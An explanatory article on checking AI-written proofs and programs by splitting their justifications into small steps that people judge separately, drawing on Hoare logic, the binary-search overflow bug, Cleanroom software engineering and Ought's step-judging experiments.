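# Verifying code and claims through trees of small checked reasoning steps, and what the checking costs

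## What a tree of checked steps is, and what it competes with

People now ask AI systems for programs and arguments that they could not easily have produced themselves, and then have to decide whether to rely on the result. They can read all of it, or they can have the AI split its justification into many small steps, each simple enough for a person to judge separately, and accept the result only if every step holds. Splitting makes each judgement easier but requires many of them. Whether it saves effort depends on how many steps someone must read and how often people misjudge them.

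In research mathematics, even people who know the subject can find it hard to decide whether a proof is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI can write checkable proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness as "hard to establish without expert review". The company first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside readers. In October it posted 722 AI-written manuscripts and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

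A user who could not have written such a proof may still be able to check one inference or calculation in it, and step-by-step checking relies on this.

### The parts of a step tree

A step tree is a justification split into small steps. Each conclusion rests on the steps below it, and the top conclusion is the claim to be certified. Each step has premises, a conclusion, and the context a reviewer needs to judge whether the conclusion follows. A step with nothing below it is a leaf, which reviewers accept as an assumption, an observation, or something obvious on inspection.

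*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a conference organiser who has to judge an AI's claim that its timetable has no clashes. To check the claim, the organiser first has to define "no clashes". They take it to mean that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. Sessions may run back to back. A statement like this, of what a result must do, is called a specification. Programs need one too, since nobody can call a program correct without saying what it should do.

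For a small one-day conference, the whole justification might fit into five steps.

| Step | Conclusion | Rests on | Context a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The timetable has no clashes | Steps 2, 3 and 4 | The specification |
| 2 | Every session falls within the hours when its speakers and room are free | Leaf | Timetable and availability records |
| 3 | No room holds two sessions at once | Leaf | Timetable, sorted by room |
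| 4 | No speaker has two sessions at once | Step 5 | The rule that back-to-back sessions do not overlap |
| 5 | Only Lee has more than one session: a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:30 to 11:00 | Leaf | Timetable, sorted by speaker |

The reviewer of step 1 takes steps 2, 3 and 4 as given and checks only whether they together imply what the specification requires, without opening the timetable. The reviewer of step 4 likewise accepts Lee's hours as given and reasons that nobody with a single session can be in two places at once. If every leaf is true and every inference is valid, the top claim must be true, even if no one person has looked at the whole tree.

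Judging a step on the assumption that its premises are correct takes some getting used to. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from a research organisation that worked on breaking thinking into small tasks, uses a sum about cookies. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen, which makes eight dozen; eight dozen is 96; 96 shared among 16 people is six each; so the answer is six. The question at each line is whether that line is correct if the earlier ones are. Suppose the first line had wrongly arrived at nine dozen. A second line that turned nine dozen into 108 would then be a perfectly good step, and a reviewer should pass it. The fault belongs to the first line, and somebody has to catch it there. (The tutorial puts the question to a language model, but a person can answer it just as well.)

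Ought (2020) built trees of this sort for claims about film reviews, with a root claim at the top, subclaims beneath it and quotations from the review as the leaves. Each judge saw only one step. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, the whole claim failed if the judges thought any step was likely invalid. In the timetable, moving Lee's panel to 10:15 makes step 5 false, so steps 4 and 1 also fail, but steps 2 and 3 are unaffected. The withdrawn manuscripts had much the same structure. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

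A failed step does not make the top claim false, though. Suppose step 5 overlooked a second speaker, Okafor, who has one session in the morning and another in the afternoon. The step is wrong and the reviewer should reject it, but the timetable still has no clash. Only the justification has failed, and the AI can repair it and try again.

A step tree also doesn't have to describe how the AI arrived at its answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations language models give of their own reasoning are often inaccurate, but that doesn't matter here, because the reviewer can check the timetable for clashes without knowing anything about the system that drew it up.

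The design of the tree affects how much there is to read. Suppose a tree has to show that no two sessions in the same room overlap, and there are forty sessions, ten in each of four rooms. Comparing every pair of sessions that share a room takes 180 comparisons. If the AI sorts each room's sessions by starting time, it can prove the same thing with 36 comparisons of neighbours and one extra step, which says that sessions cannot overlap if each ends before the next begins. Checking the second tree takes about a fifth of the work.

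### Writing it, reading it, or checking its steps

The organiser has two alternatives to checking a step tree: drawing up the timetable alone, without the AI (direct writing), or reading through the AI's timetable in one piece (whole review). The comparison between the three counts only human effort, however long the AI spends building the tree.

In direct writing, the person does everything and can keep the specification in their head. This is an advantage, because writing down what one wants is slow and people leave things out. But people also make mistakes when they write directly. Zhang and colleagues draw on psychological work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at scrutinising their own. For many tasks, the user also lacks the skill to write the result, and the relevant comparison is then the cost of hiring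 someone who can.

In whole review, the AI does the writing and a person works out where the result might be wrong. For a short timetable this is probably the best choice. It gets harder as the work grows, and harder still when the author makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models made mistakes no human who understood the terminology would make. Experienced readers of proofs skim the parts that a competent author would get right, which is dangerous when the author is an AI. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is an extreme case of length at 1,147 pages. The Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that a committee of five physicists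 is holding the proof back until they are convinced it is correct.

With a step tree, the AI writes both the result and its justification, and people judge the steps. The tree lays out everything the claim depends on, so they no longer have to search for the weak points. Several people can share the checking without anyone reading the whole tree.

The person who will rely on the result still has two jobs. The first is to make sure that the list of things to check includes everything in the specification. Zhang and colleagues have the organiser write out the list of requirements from the timetable before the dialogue with the AI begins, so that nothing the AI says later can change what gets checked. The second is to make sure that the specification covers what the user cares about. If Lee needs ten minutes to walk from the keynote to a panel in another building, the timetable above passes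 all five steps and still fails on the day. An organiser who knows the buildings would have left a gap without thinking about it. Whole review might also catch the problem, because a reader who sees the full timetable can notice things that no one asked about, while a reviewer who sees only step 4 would miss it.

Splitting also adds the time each reviewer spends learning the definitions and surroundings needed to judge a step. This takes almost no time for the timetable, but for a program or a proof it can easily take longer than the judgement itself. Suppose a tree has thirty steps that each take a minute to judge, after five minutes spent learning a shared set of definitions. One person needs 35 minutes to check all thirty. Thirty people who check one step each need three hours in total, because every one of them has to learn the definitions. In their model of human checking, Zhang and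 colleagues include the required context in the load of a check, along with the material under test. They also recommend that any experiment on the question count the time people spend choosing what to ask and finding the evidence.

### Two kinds of error, and the price of avoiding them

A review can pass a false claim or a wrong program (a false acceptance), or it can reject a true claim or a correct program (a false rejection). Which error matters more depends on the use. In its film-review study, Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances and tried to pass as many true claims as possible only within that limit. The same priority seems right for software that controls a medical device, but a false rejection might be the bigger nuisance for a draft timetable that people can fix by email.

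The two rates measure what share of wrong programs a review accepts and what share of right programs it rejects. Users often want to know what share of the accepted programs are wrong, which also depends on how good the AI that wrote them is. For example, a review might accept 10 per cent of wrong programs and reject 20 per cent of right ones. If ten of a hundred programs are wrong, it accepts 73, one of which is wrong. If fifty are wrong, it accepts 45, five of which are wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rises from about one in seventy to one in nine, even though the reviewers are equally good in both cases.

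The time a review takes means little without knowing how often it misses faults and how often it rejects sound work. A reviewer can take no time at all by approving or rejecting everything unread. Suppose that reading a whole timetable takes two hours and misses a clash one time in ten, while checking its step tree takes one hour and misses a clash three times in ten. To reduce the tree's misses, the organiser could have a second group check it again and accept the timetable only if both groups pass it. If the groups err independently, both will miss a clash about nine times in a hundred, which roughly matches reading the whole timetable but also takes two hours. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a step that confuses one reader will often confuse the next. The second check also makes it more likely that a sound timetable is rejected. If each group wrongly rejects a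 sound timetable one time in twenty, again independently, the pair will do so nearly one time in ten.

So it makes sense to fix the two error rates first, then ask which option reaches them with the least human time. Zhang and colleagues similarly set a ceiling δ on the probability of accepting a false claim and a ceiling γ on the probability of rejecting a true one. They then compare a single check of the whole claim with a series of small checks, giving both the same tools and the same total budget of effort. Their comparison is mathematical and assumes a level of reliability for the human checkers. They say that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably. Direct writing has to meet the same standard, with a false acceptance corresponding to a clash that the organiser wrote into the timetable and never noticed.

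### Why alignment researchers study small steps

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the work depends on human judgement, because people's verdicts shape what a system learns in training and somebody has to approve what it produces in use. This judgement becomes less reliable once systems know more than the people judging them. A supervisor who sees only finished answers will sometimes approve a wrong one because it looks right, and training on such approvals teaches a system to produce answers that look right. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a chapter of the same tutorial as the cookie sum, distinguishes systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly from systems that people supervise only by their final results.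 If a supervisor can understand each step, they do not need to match the system's knowledge of the whole.

Factored cognition, the broader idea behind this, means doing a large thinking task through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought's project page *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but its answer reaches you at once. If each copy can use 100 copies of its own, those two layers contain some 2,500 hours of thought, more than a working year, although no one has thought for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought asked which tasks such an arrangement could and could not handle. It was interested in the practical use of this for training. If people can do hard thinking in small recorded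 pieces, machine learning can imitate the pieces, and repeated use of the trained system can do the whole task. That is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, an alignment proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano.

Checking a step tree requires less of people than full factored cognition, where they must first work out how to split a problem into small tasks. For a hard problem, that may be most of the thinking. With a step tree, the AI supplies both the answer and the split. People only have to judge the pieces, although the AI they are supervising chose those pieces.

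## Breaking a program's correctness into steps a person can check

Programmers have long had rules for splitting a claim about code into smaller claims. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces them to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's rules split the claim by following the text of the program, so each assignment, branch and loop gets a few smaller claims. An AI that has written a program can use the same rules to build a step tree for it.

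### Before and after

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, described a piece of code by what is true before and after it runs. A precondition is a statement about the variables that has to be true before the code starts. A postcondition is a statement that is true once the code has finished. Programmers now usually write the two in braces on either side of the code:

`{x ≥ 0}   x = x + 1   {x ≥ 1}`

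This means that if x is at least 0 before the assignment, and the assignment finishes, x is at least 1 afterwards. A whole program's specification has the same form. Its precondition describes what the caller must supply, and its postcondition describes what the caller gets back.

Each kind of code has a rule that replaces one such claim with smaller ones. In the table, A and B are pieces of code, T is a test, and the other capital letters are statements about the variables.

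| Code | Claim | Smaller claims that are enough to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `{P} x = f {R}` | P implies R with `f` written in place of `x` |
| Sequence | `{P} A; B {R}` | `{P} A {M}` and `{M} B {R}`, for some M that is true in between |
| Branch | `{P} if (T) A else B {R}` | `{P and T} A {R}` and `{P and not T} B {R}` |
| Loop | `{P} while (T) A {R}` | P implies I; `{I and T} A {I}`; I and not T together imply R |

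(Hoare's paper covers assignments, sequences and loops. Later authors added the rule for branches.)

The assignment rule works backwards. To show that `low ≥ 0` is true after `low = mid + 1`, we substitute `mid + 1` for `low` and show that `mid + 1 ≥ 0` was true before the assignment. Anyone who knows that `mid` isn't negative can see that this holds.

Loops are harder because nobody can check every pass separately. The statement I in the table is a loop invariant, something that is true before the first pass and that every pass leaves true. So it is still true when the loop stops, however many passes there were, and the test T has then failed. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides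 17 by 5, the values of (r, q) are (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + y × q equals 17 each time. At the end r is smaller than y, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2.

Hoare's formal proof of this takes twelve lines for a program with four assignments and one loop, and he called it "excessively tedious". Ten of the lines only apply a rule, and the other two state facts of arithmetic. An author writing for people can merge most of those ten into adjacent lines, as the tree in the next part does.

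The rules don't establish whether a loop stops. If y is 0, Hoare's loop keeps subtracting 0 from r and never stops, but all twelve lines of the proof are still valid. A step tree therefore needs a separate step to show that each loop ends.

### Binary search in ten steps

Binary search finds a value, called the key, in a sorted array. It looks at the middle value, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. The Java code below is slightly simplified from the version Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library and published in *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006).

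```java
1   int search(int[] a, int key) {
2       int low = 0;
3       int high = a.length - 1;
4       while (low <= high) {
5           int mid = (low + high) / 2;
6           if (a[mid] < key)      low = mid + 1;
7           else if (a[mid] > key) high = mid - 1;
8           else                   return mid;
9       }
10      return -1;
11  }
```

Positions count from 0, so an array of n values has positions 0 to n − 1. To search for 21 in the array 3, 8, 8, 15, 21, 40, the function first checks position 2, which holds 8. That is too small, so it sets low to 3, checks position 4, finds 21 and returns 4.

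The specification is that if the array is in ascending order, the function returns a position that holds the key, or −1 if no position does.

The invariant is that low is at least 0, high is at most n − 1, and no position outside the inclusive range from low to high holds the key.

| Step | Conclusion | Rests on | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function always returns a correct answer | 2, 3, 4, 5 | The loop ends, no array access fails, and both kinds of answer are correct |
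| 2 | An answer of −1 is correct | 6 | The loop has ended, so low exceeds high and the range is empty; the invariant rules out every position outside it |
| 3 | An answer of mid is correct | 5 | `a[mid]` is neither smaller nor larger than the key, so it equals the key |
| 4 | The loop ends | 10 | Every pass either returns or removes at least position mid from the range |
| 5 | `a[mid]` always exists | 6, 10 | mid lies between low and high, and the invariant keeps low at 0 or above and high at n − 1 or below |
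| 6 | The invariant holds every time line 4 runs | 7, 8, 9 | It holds the first time, and lines 6 and 7 preserve it |
| 7 | The invariant holds the first time | Leaf | The range from 0 to n − 1 is the whole array |
| 8 | Line 6 preserves the invariant | 10 | The array is sorted, so every value up to position mid is smaller than the key |
| 9 | Line 7 preserves the invariant | 10 | The array is sorted, so every value from position mid onwards is larger than the key |
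| 10 | mid lies between low and high | Leaf | It is their average, rounded down |

Step 8 applies Hoare's rules. Line 6 sets low to mid + 1, so the reviewer writes mid + 1 in place of low in the invariant and checks whether the result was true before the line ran. It was true if no position up to mid holds the key. The value at mid is smaller than the key, and because the array is sorted, so is every value before it. The reviewer must also check that mid + 1 is at least 0, which follows from step 10 and the old invariant. The reviewer can do all this without knowing how the loop ends or what the function returns.

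The loop rule only covers what is true when the test on line 4 fails. Line 8 leaves the loop partway through a pass, so step 3 checks its answer separately.

The tree has ten steps, about one for each of the code's eleven lines. The conclusions and reasons come to about 200 words, and the specification and invariant add another 45. For a function this short, the tree is longer than the code, and an experienced programmer might well prefer to read the code. But binary search is harder to read or write correctly than it looks. Bloch recalls that the computer scientist Jon Bentley once asked a class of new doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon to write one, and that most of their versions were broken.

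### The missing premise

Step 10 is false. An `int` in Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If an array has 1.5 billion values and the key is near the end, then on the first pass low is 0, high is 1,499,999,999 and mid is 749,999,999. The value there is too small, so low becomes 750,000,000. On the second pass low + high should be 2,249,999,999, but the computer gets −2,044,967,297. It halves this and looks for a value at position −1,022,483,648. Java stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable.

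The fault was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley had made the same mistake in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, where he proved a binary search correct and then tested it. According to Bloch, Bentley's proof described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. Nobody challenged that description for two decades, when few people had arrays with a billion values.

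Every step in the tree except step 10 follows from the steps it rests on. A reviewer who sees only step 10 would very likely pass it too, because the average of two numbers does lie between them. But the step also needs the premise that low + high is no more than 2,147,483,647. The author left that premise out, so no reviewer had to judge it. If the author had included it as a leaf, someone would have had to explain why the sum could never be larger.

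The author can repair the tree by adding a precondition that limits the array to about a billion values, or can change line 5 to `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`, where no intermediate result is larger than high. The sum `mid + 1` on line 6 needs the same check. It passes because mid is at most n − 1 and n fits in an `int`.

Hoare had anticipated the problem in 1969. He listed three things a machine might do when a number gets too large: stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round. He chose nine axioms of arithmetic that hold in all three cases. Nobody can prove from these axioms alone that low + high is at least as large as low, because on a machine that wraps round it sometimes isn't. A programmer who attempted the proof carefully would have got stuck at step 10 and had to state the extra assumption as a precondition. A person who reads the word "average" has no reason to question the step,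 but a proof checker, a program that mechanically confirms each step of a formal proof, can enforce this level of detail.

Bloch's published fix for C was itself wrong at first. He corrected it in 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when adding two signed numbers overflows. *A survey of binary search* mentions a long argument over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. The answer makes little difference to someone relying on the tree, because the tree lacks the premise either way. Reviewers can guard against known gaps of this sort with a standing checklist that asks, for example, whether the result of every calculation fits, but a checklist won't help with a gap that nobody has met before.

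### Fixed questions in place of debugging

In the 1980s a group at IBM made this kind of checking part of ordinary software development, in a method called Cleanroom. Programmers wrote a specification, designed the program, checked it together in review meetings, and handed it to separate testers without ever running it. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, wanted to prevent mistakes by reasoning about the program before anyone ran it.

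Their steps differ a little from Hoare's. Beside each sequence, branch or loop, the author writes what that part should do to the data, and the reviewers compare this note with the code. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, a 1993 account, lists the questions:

- For a sequence: does the first part followed by the second do what the note describes?
- For a branch: does the first option do it whenever the test is true, and does the second do it whenever the test is false?
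- For a loop: is it certain to end? When the test is true, does one pass followed by what the note describes have the same effect as the note alone? When the test is false, is doing nothing already enough?

One of Linger's examples is a loop that starts with a non-negative whole number x and subtracts 2 while x is greater than 1. Its note reads "set odd x to 1, even x to 0". The loop ends because x keeps falling. Subtracting 2 doesn't change whether x is odd or even, so applying the note after one pass gives the same result as applying it right away. When the loop stops, x is 0 or 1, which the note would leave unchanged. Reviewers can therefore answer all three questions without writing an invariant, although someone has to write a good note first.

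A reviewer can count the questions before starting. In Linger's example, a procedure that rearranges a queue so that odd numbers come before even ones requires fifteen questions: nine for three loops, two for one branch and four for four sequences. The binary search above requires nine by the same count, setting aside the early return. The total grows with the number of structures in the code, which is a great advantage over testing every route through a program. Twenty branches in a row create more than a million routes but require only forty questions.

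Every member of the review team had to agree on every answer, so a mistake got through only if all of them missed it. Linger writes that a team can settle most questions in a few seconds. The notes and specifications took more effort. Mills and colleagues report about four times as much specification text as design text for COBOL/SF, an IBM product that reorganises old COBOL programs.

The inventors of Cleanroom report impressive results, but their figures compare different teams and programs. Linger reports an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines in all testing, across more than half a million lines of Cleanroom code, and puts ordinary software at 30 to 50 per thousand when its first tests begin. Mills and colleagues report that teams found over 90 per cent of defects before the first run, compared with a customary 60 per cent.

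A comparison within one early project is more useful. Developers verified about half of the product with Cleanroom methods and debugged the rest in the usual way. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures. This would be strong evidence if the parts had been assigned at random, but Mills and colleagues don't say how the developers chose which parts to verify.

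Some of the errors that the checking missed closely resembled the missing premise in step 10. An eleven-member team writing a layout editor for printed graphics had 5.1 errors per thousand lines, the highest rate in Linger's list. The program relied on a large amount of code from another supplier. Linger attributes 3.2 of the 5.1 to the interface with that code and to misunderstandings of C and the windowing system.

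### The Maryland experiment

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) reports a controlled experiment at the University of Maryland. Fifteen student teams, nearly all of three people, built the same electronic message system in six weeks. The students had an average of 1.6 years of professional experience. Ten teams used Cleanroom, which meant they could check their syntax but couldn't run their programs, and relied on code reading, walkthroughs and inspections. The other five could run and debug their programs as they liked. Teams in both groups submitted several versions for independent testing during development, and the finished systems were between 800 and 2,300 lines long.

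| Average per team | Cleanroom | Control | Significance, all teams | Significance without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Successful tests, repeated failures left out | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Successful tests, repeated failures included | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |

The significance figure is the probability of a gap at least this large in Cleanroom's favour if the method made no difference. None of the three results is significant at the usual 0.05 level. One control "team" was an experienced programmer working alone, who did worse than the others in some respects. Leaving that person out weakens every result. All ten Cleanroom teams made every delivery they had scheduled, compared with two of the five control teams.

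The design has other weaknesses. The Cleanroom teams took the course in 1982 and the control teams in 1983, so a difference between the two years could explain part of the gap. The researchers thought any such bias would favour the control group, since part of the course came earlier in 1983 and one instructor was teaching it for the second time. Selby tested the programs himself, and the score for functions delivered depended on judgement. More important here, the experiment tested Cleanroom as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of checking small steps from that of careful reading or of not being allowed to run the program.

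Selby and colleagues also didn't measure how much effort the teams spent, though Mills and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign of better productivity. The average Cleanroom team was connected to the computer for 41 hours and the average control team for 71, but the Cleanroom teams could have spent any number of hours reading away from the machine. The experiment gives some reason to think that teams can produce working software by reading and reasoning alone, but no evidence on whether doing so takes less effort.

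### What keeps the steps small, and what multiplies them

The tree for a program that calls the binary search above can use the search's specification as a single premise instead of repeating its ten steps, so someone reviewing that tree doesn't need to know what low and high are. If an AI later replaces the search with a faster one that meets the same specification, the rest of the tree remains valid. Hoare pointed out this advantage, and it is the main reason the number of steps can grow roughly in proportion to a program's length.

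It works only if the specification covers everything that passes between the two parts. The ten steps also assume that nothing else changes the array during the search. If another part of the program can write to it, step 8 no longer follows, because a value that was too small earlier may have changed.

Shared data quickly multiplies the steps to check. Suppose a program has five facts that must stay true of some shared data, and twelve routines that write to it. Someone has to check that each routine preserves each fact, which makes sixty steps. If only three routines can write to the data and the others have to call those three, there are fifteen steps. Running two processes at the same time adds many more. If each process has ten actions and relies on a different fact before each one, someone has to check that every action of one process preserves every fact the other relies on, which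 adds two hundred steps.

Pointers cause similar trouble. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of another piece of data, so a program can change x without naming it. Hoare's assignment rule substitutes one name for another, and it fails if two names might refer to the same data. The tree then needs extra steps to show that they don't. Hoare listed pointers and jumps among the features that would present real difficulty.

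Even in a short loop, coding style affects how many steps the reasoning takes. In *How We (Don't) Reason About Code*, Teodorescu (2021) wrote out the reasoning for two C++ loops that both print every value in a list. The loop that takes each value in turn needed 8 steps. The loop that uses a numbered counter needed 20, because the counter has to start in the right place, stay within the list, and visit every position. Teodorescu also stated as a premise that the list had fewer than a thousand elements, the kind of statement missing from step 10. Teodorescu admits that programmers don't normally go through the 20 steps. They recognise a familiar pattern and assume it works. This usually serves them well, but a loop that counts down to zero using a number type that can't be negative looks equally familiar even though it never stops.

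The form of a program affects the size of its tree, so it makes sense to choose the program with the tree in mind. Mills and colleagues told their programmers that if a program looked hard to verify, they should revise the program rather than the verification. *P³* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that write both code and a formal proof. Most of these systems settle on the code before looking for a proof, and awkward code can force them to prove extra facts that have little to do with the specification. *P³* proposes planning the code and proof together. A person might resent rewriting working code to make it easier to check, but an AI can do it without taking up a person's time.

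Some systems, however, can't be made simple. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, an essay by an engineer who spent seven and a half years designing and testing processors, argues that no one can reason informally about a fast modern chip. Chips owe their speed to caches, which keep copies of recently used data, and to starting work before it is certain to be needed. Both involve a lot of changing internal state. The engineer's company relied mainly on testing, and in that time customers found only one logical fault, in the caches. This is one company's experience, but step trees should be compared with testing as well as with reading, and testing may do better where there is a lot of state and specifications are hard to write.

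### Justifications that language models write

Language models can now fill in a justification of this kind for real code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) of Meta asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two proposed changes to a program would pass and fail the same tests. The model could read the whole program but couldn't run it. It reasoned without a set format in one condition, and in the other it had to fill in a form with definitions, a premise about what each change does, a prediction for every test traced through the code, and a conclusion that referred back to the definitions.

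One pair of changes to Django, a popular web framework, shows why the form helps. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed `format` was Python's standard function and so judged the changes equivalent. With the form, it looked up the definition and found that the same file defined its own `format`, which expected a date and would fail when given a number. The whole answer depended on which function `format` referred to, a leaf that was easy to assume and quick to check.

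On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the form raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 per cent, and the model took 2.8 times as many steps to reach an answer. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0 to 93.0 per cent. For pairs that behaved differently, it rose only from 78.6 to 82.9 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 different pairs, which would mean that the form cut false alarms from 22 to 7 but missed differences only from 15 to 12. When checking a new program against one known to be right, missing a difference means accepting a wrong program, and the form did little to reduce these errors.

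The results were better on 200 changes, half of them correct, that another AI system had written to fix real bugs. Given a known correct change to compare with, Opus 4.5 judged 93.0 per cent of the changes correctly with the form and 87.0 per cent without it. In the remaining errors, the model sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed what outside code did from its name, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it as unimportant.

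Ugare and Chandra marked only the final answers, because judging the steps would have required experts. The figures therefore measure how much writing a structured justification helps a model reach the right answer, not whether the steps were sound or whether a person could have spotted the bad ones. A guess about outside code, stated as a premise, could look as reasonable to a reviewer as the average in step 10.

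Other systems check the individual steps by machine. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) has a model turn the claims in an answer about code into formal statements, so that software can compare them with facts extracted from the code. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), one model proposes a loop invariant with a numbered proof in ordinary language, and a second model rewrites each inference as a logical formula. If a formula fails, the system tells the first model which numbered step to repair. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules at the top of the tree to determine whether the evidence is enough for a verdict, rather than leaving that judgment to the model that collected the evidence.

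## How well people judge one step without seeing the rest

Most readers would have accepted step 10 of the binary search, the false claim about an average, because it looks obviously true. A step tree depends on many small judgements like that one, so it matters how often people get them wrong. The most direct evidence comes from Ought's film-review experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment was small, and the judges disagreed with each other a lot.

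### The film-review experiment

For each tree, an employee read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The employee had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. A second person who had read the review added rebuttals, quotations meant to undermine each step.

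Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, a layer of subclaims separated the claim from the quotations, and the average tree had 4.2 steps. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. Each judge gave a probability that the conclusion was true.

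At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their answers by taking a chosen percentile and passing the step if the result was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step passes if the threshold is lower than that. For each depth, the researchers looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

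| What the judges saw | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

At depth 2 the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. Rejecting most false claims doesn't necessarily show good judgement. The depth-0 judges knew nothing about the reviews, and their median answer was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, but they accepted no false claims because the best-fitting rule rejected nearly everything.

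With only 25 false claims, one acceptance is compatible with a long-run rate as high as 20 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers picked the settings after seeing the data. Other settings give quite different results for the same depth-2 judgements (the last row follows from the rates that Ought reports):

| Combined score for a step | Threshold | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
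|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the lowest answer | 23% | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 9 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
| Median | 75% | 4 of 25 | 18 of 24 |

The median rule did worse than the 1st-percentile rule on both kinds of error, so one doubtful judge seems to have been more informative than the typical judge, at least in this sample. Judges tended to believe what they read. Their average answer was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps whose conclusions the experts thought false. They unanimously accepted some true claims but never unanimously rejected a false one.

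Judges' scores varied widely even when they saw the same few lines. Some of this may be because people use percentages differently, so that one person's 60 is another's 80. Even so, when about a quarter of the judges gave a step a very low score, the main claim was usually false. Ten trees had at least one step with a 25th-percentile score below 25 per cent, and the main claim was false in nine of them. The other sixteen false claims had no step with a 25th-percentile score that low.

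It's also unclear whether splitting helped. The results at depths 1 and 2 are too close to separate, even though judges of the main claim could read up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1. No group of judges read the whole review, so the experiment can't compare using a step tree with reading the whole review. Each depth-2 tree used about 32 judgements for a claim that one person could have assessed by reading a single page.

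Ought lists other limitations. The same employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many judges saw several steps of the same tree, though the researchers tried to avoid this and dropped answers from people who said it had affected them. The researchers also thought the task might have been too unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arithmetic.

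### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, which produced nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. They examined each error individually, and a single error could have several causes.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges failed to notice that something was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These all sound relevant and seem to add up to the claim, but they leave out whether the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The judges assumed that it was, when in fact the reviewer was excited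 about the film's artistic treatment of history.

The rebuttals couldn't help because critics could only quote the review, not explain that an argument skipped a step. Ought proposed letting critics write their own objections but hadn't yet tried it.

Missing context caused a different kind of error. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on two quotations calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", either of which could describe teenagers. The full review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal. The judges reasoned sensibly from what they had. Similarly, `format` was misleading in the earlier Django example because the definition that changed its meaning was elsewhere in the file.

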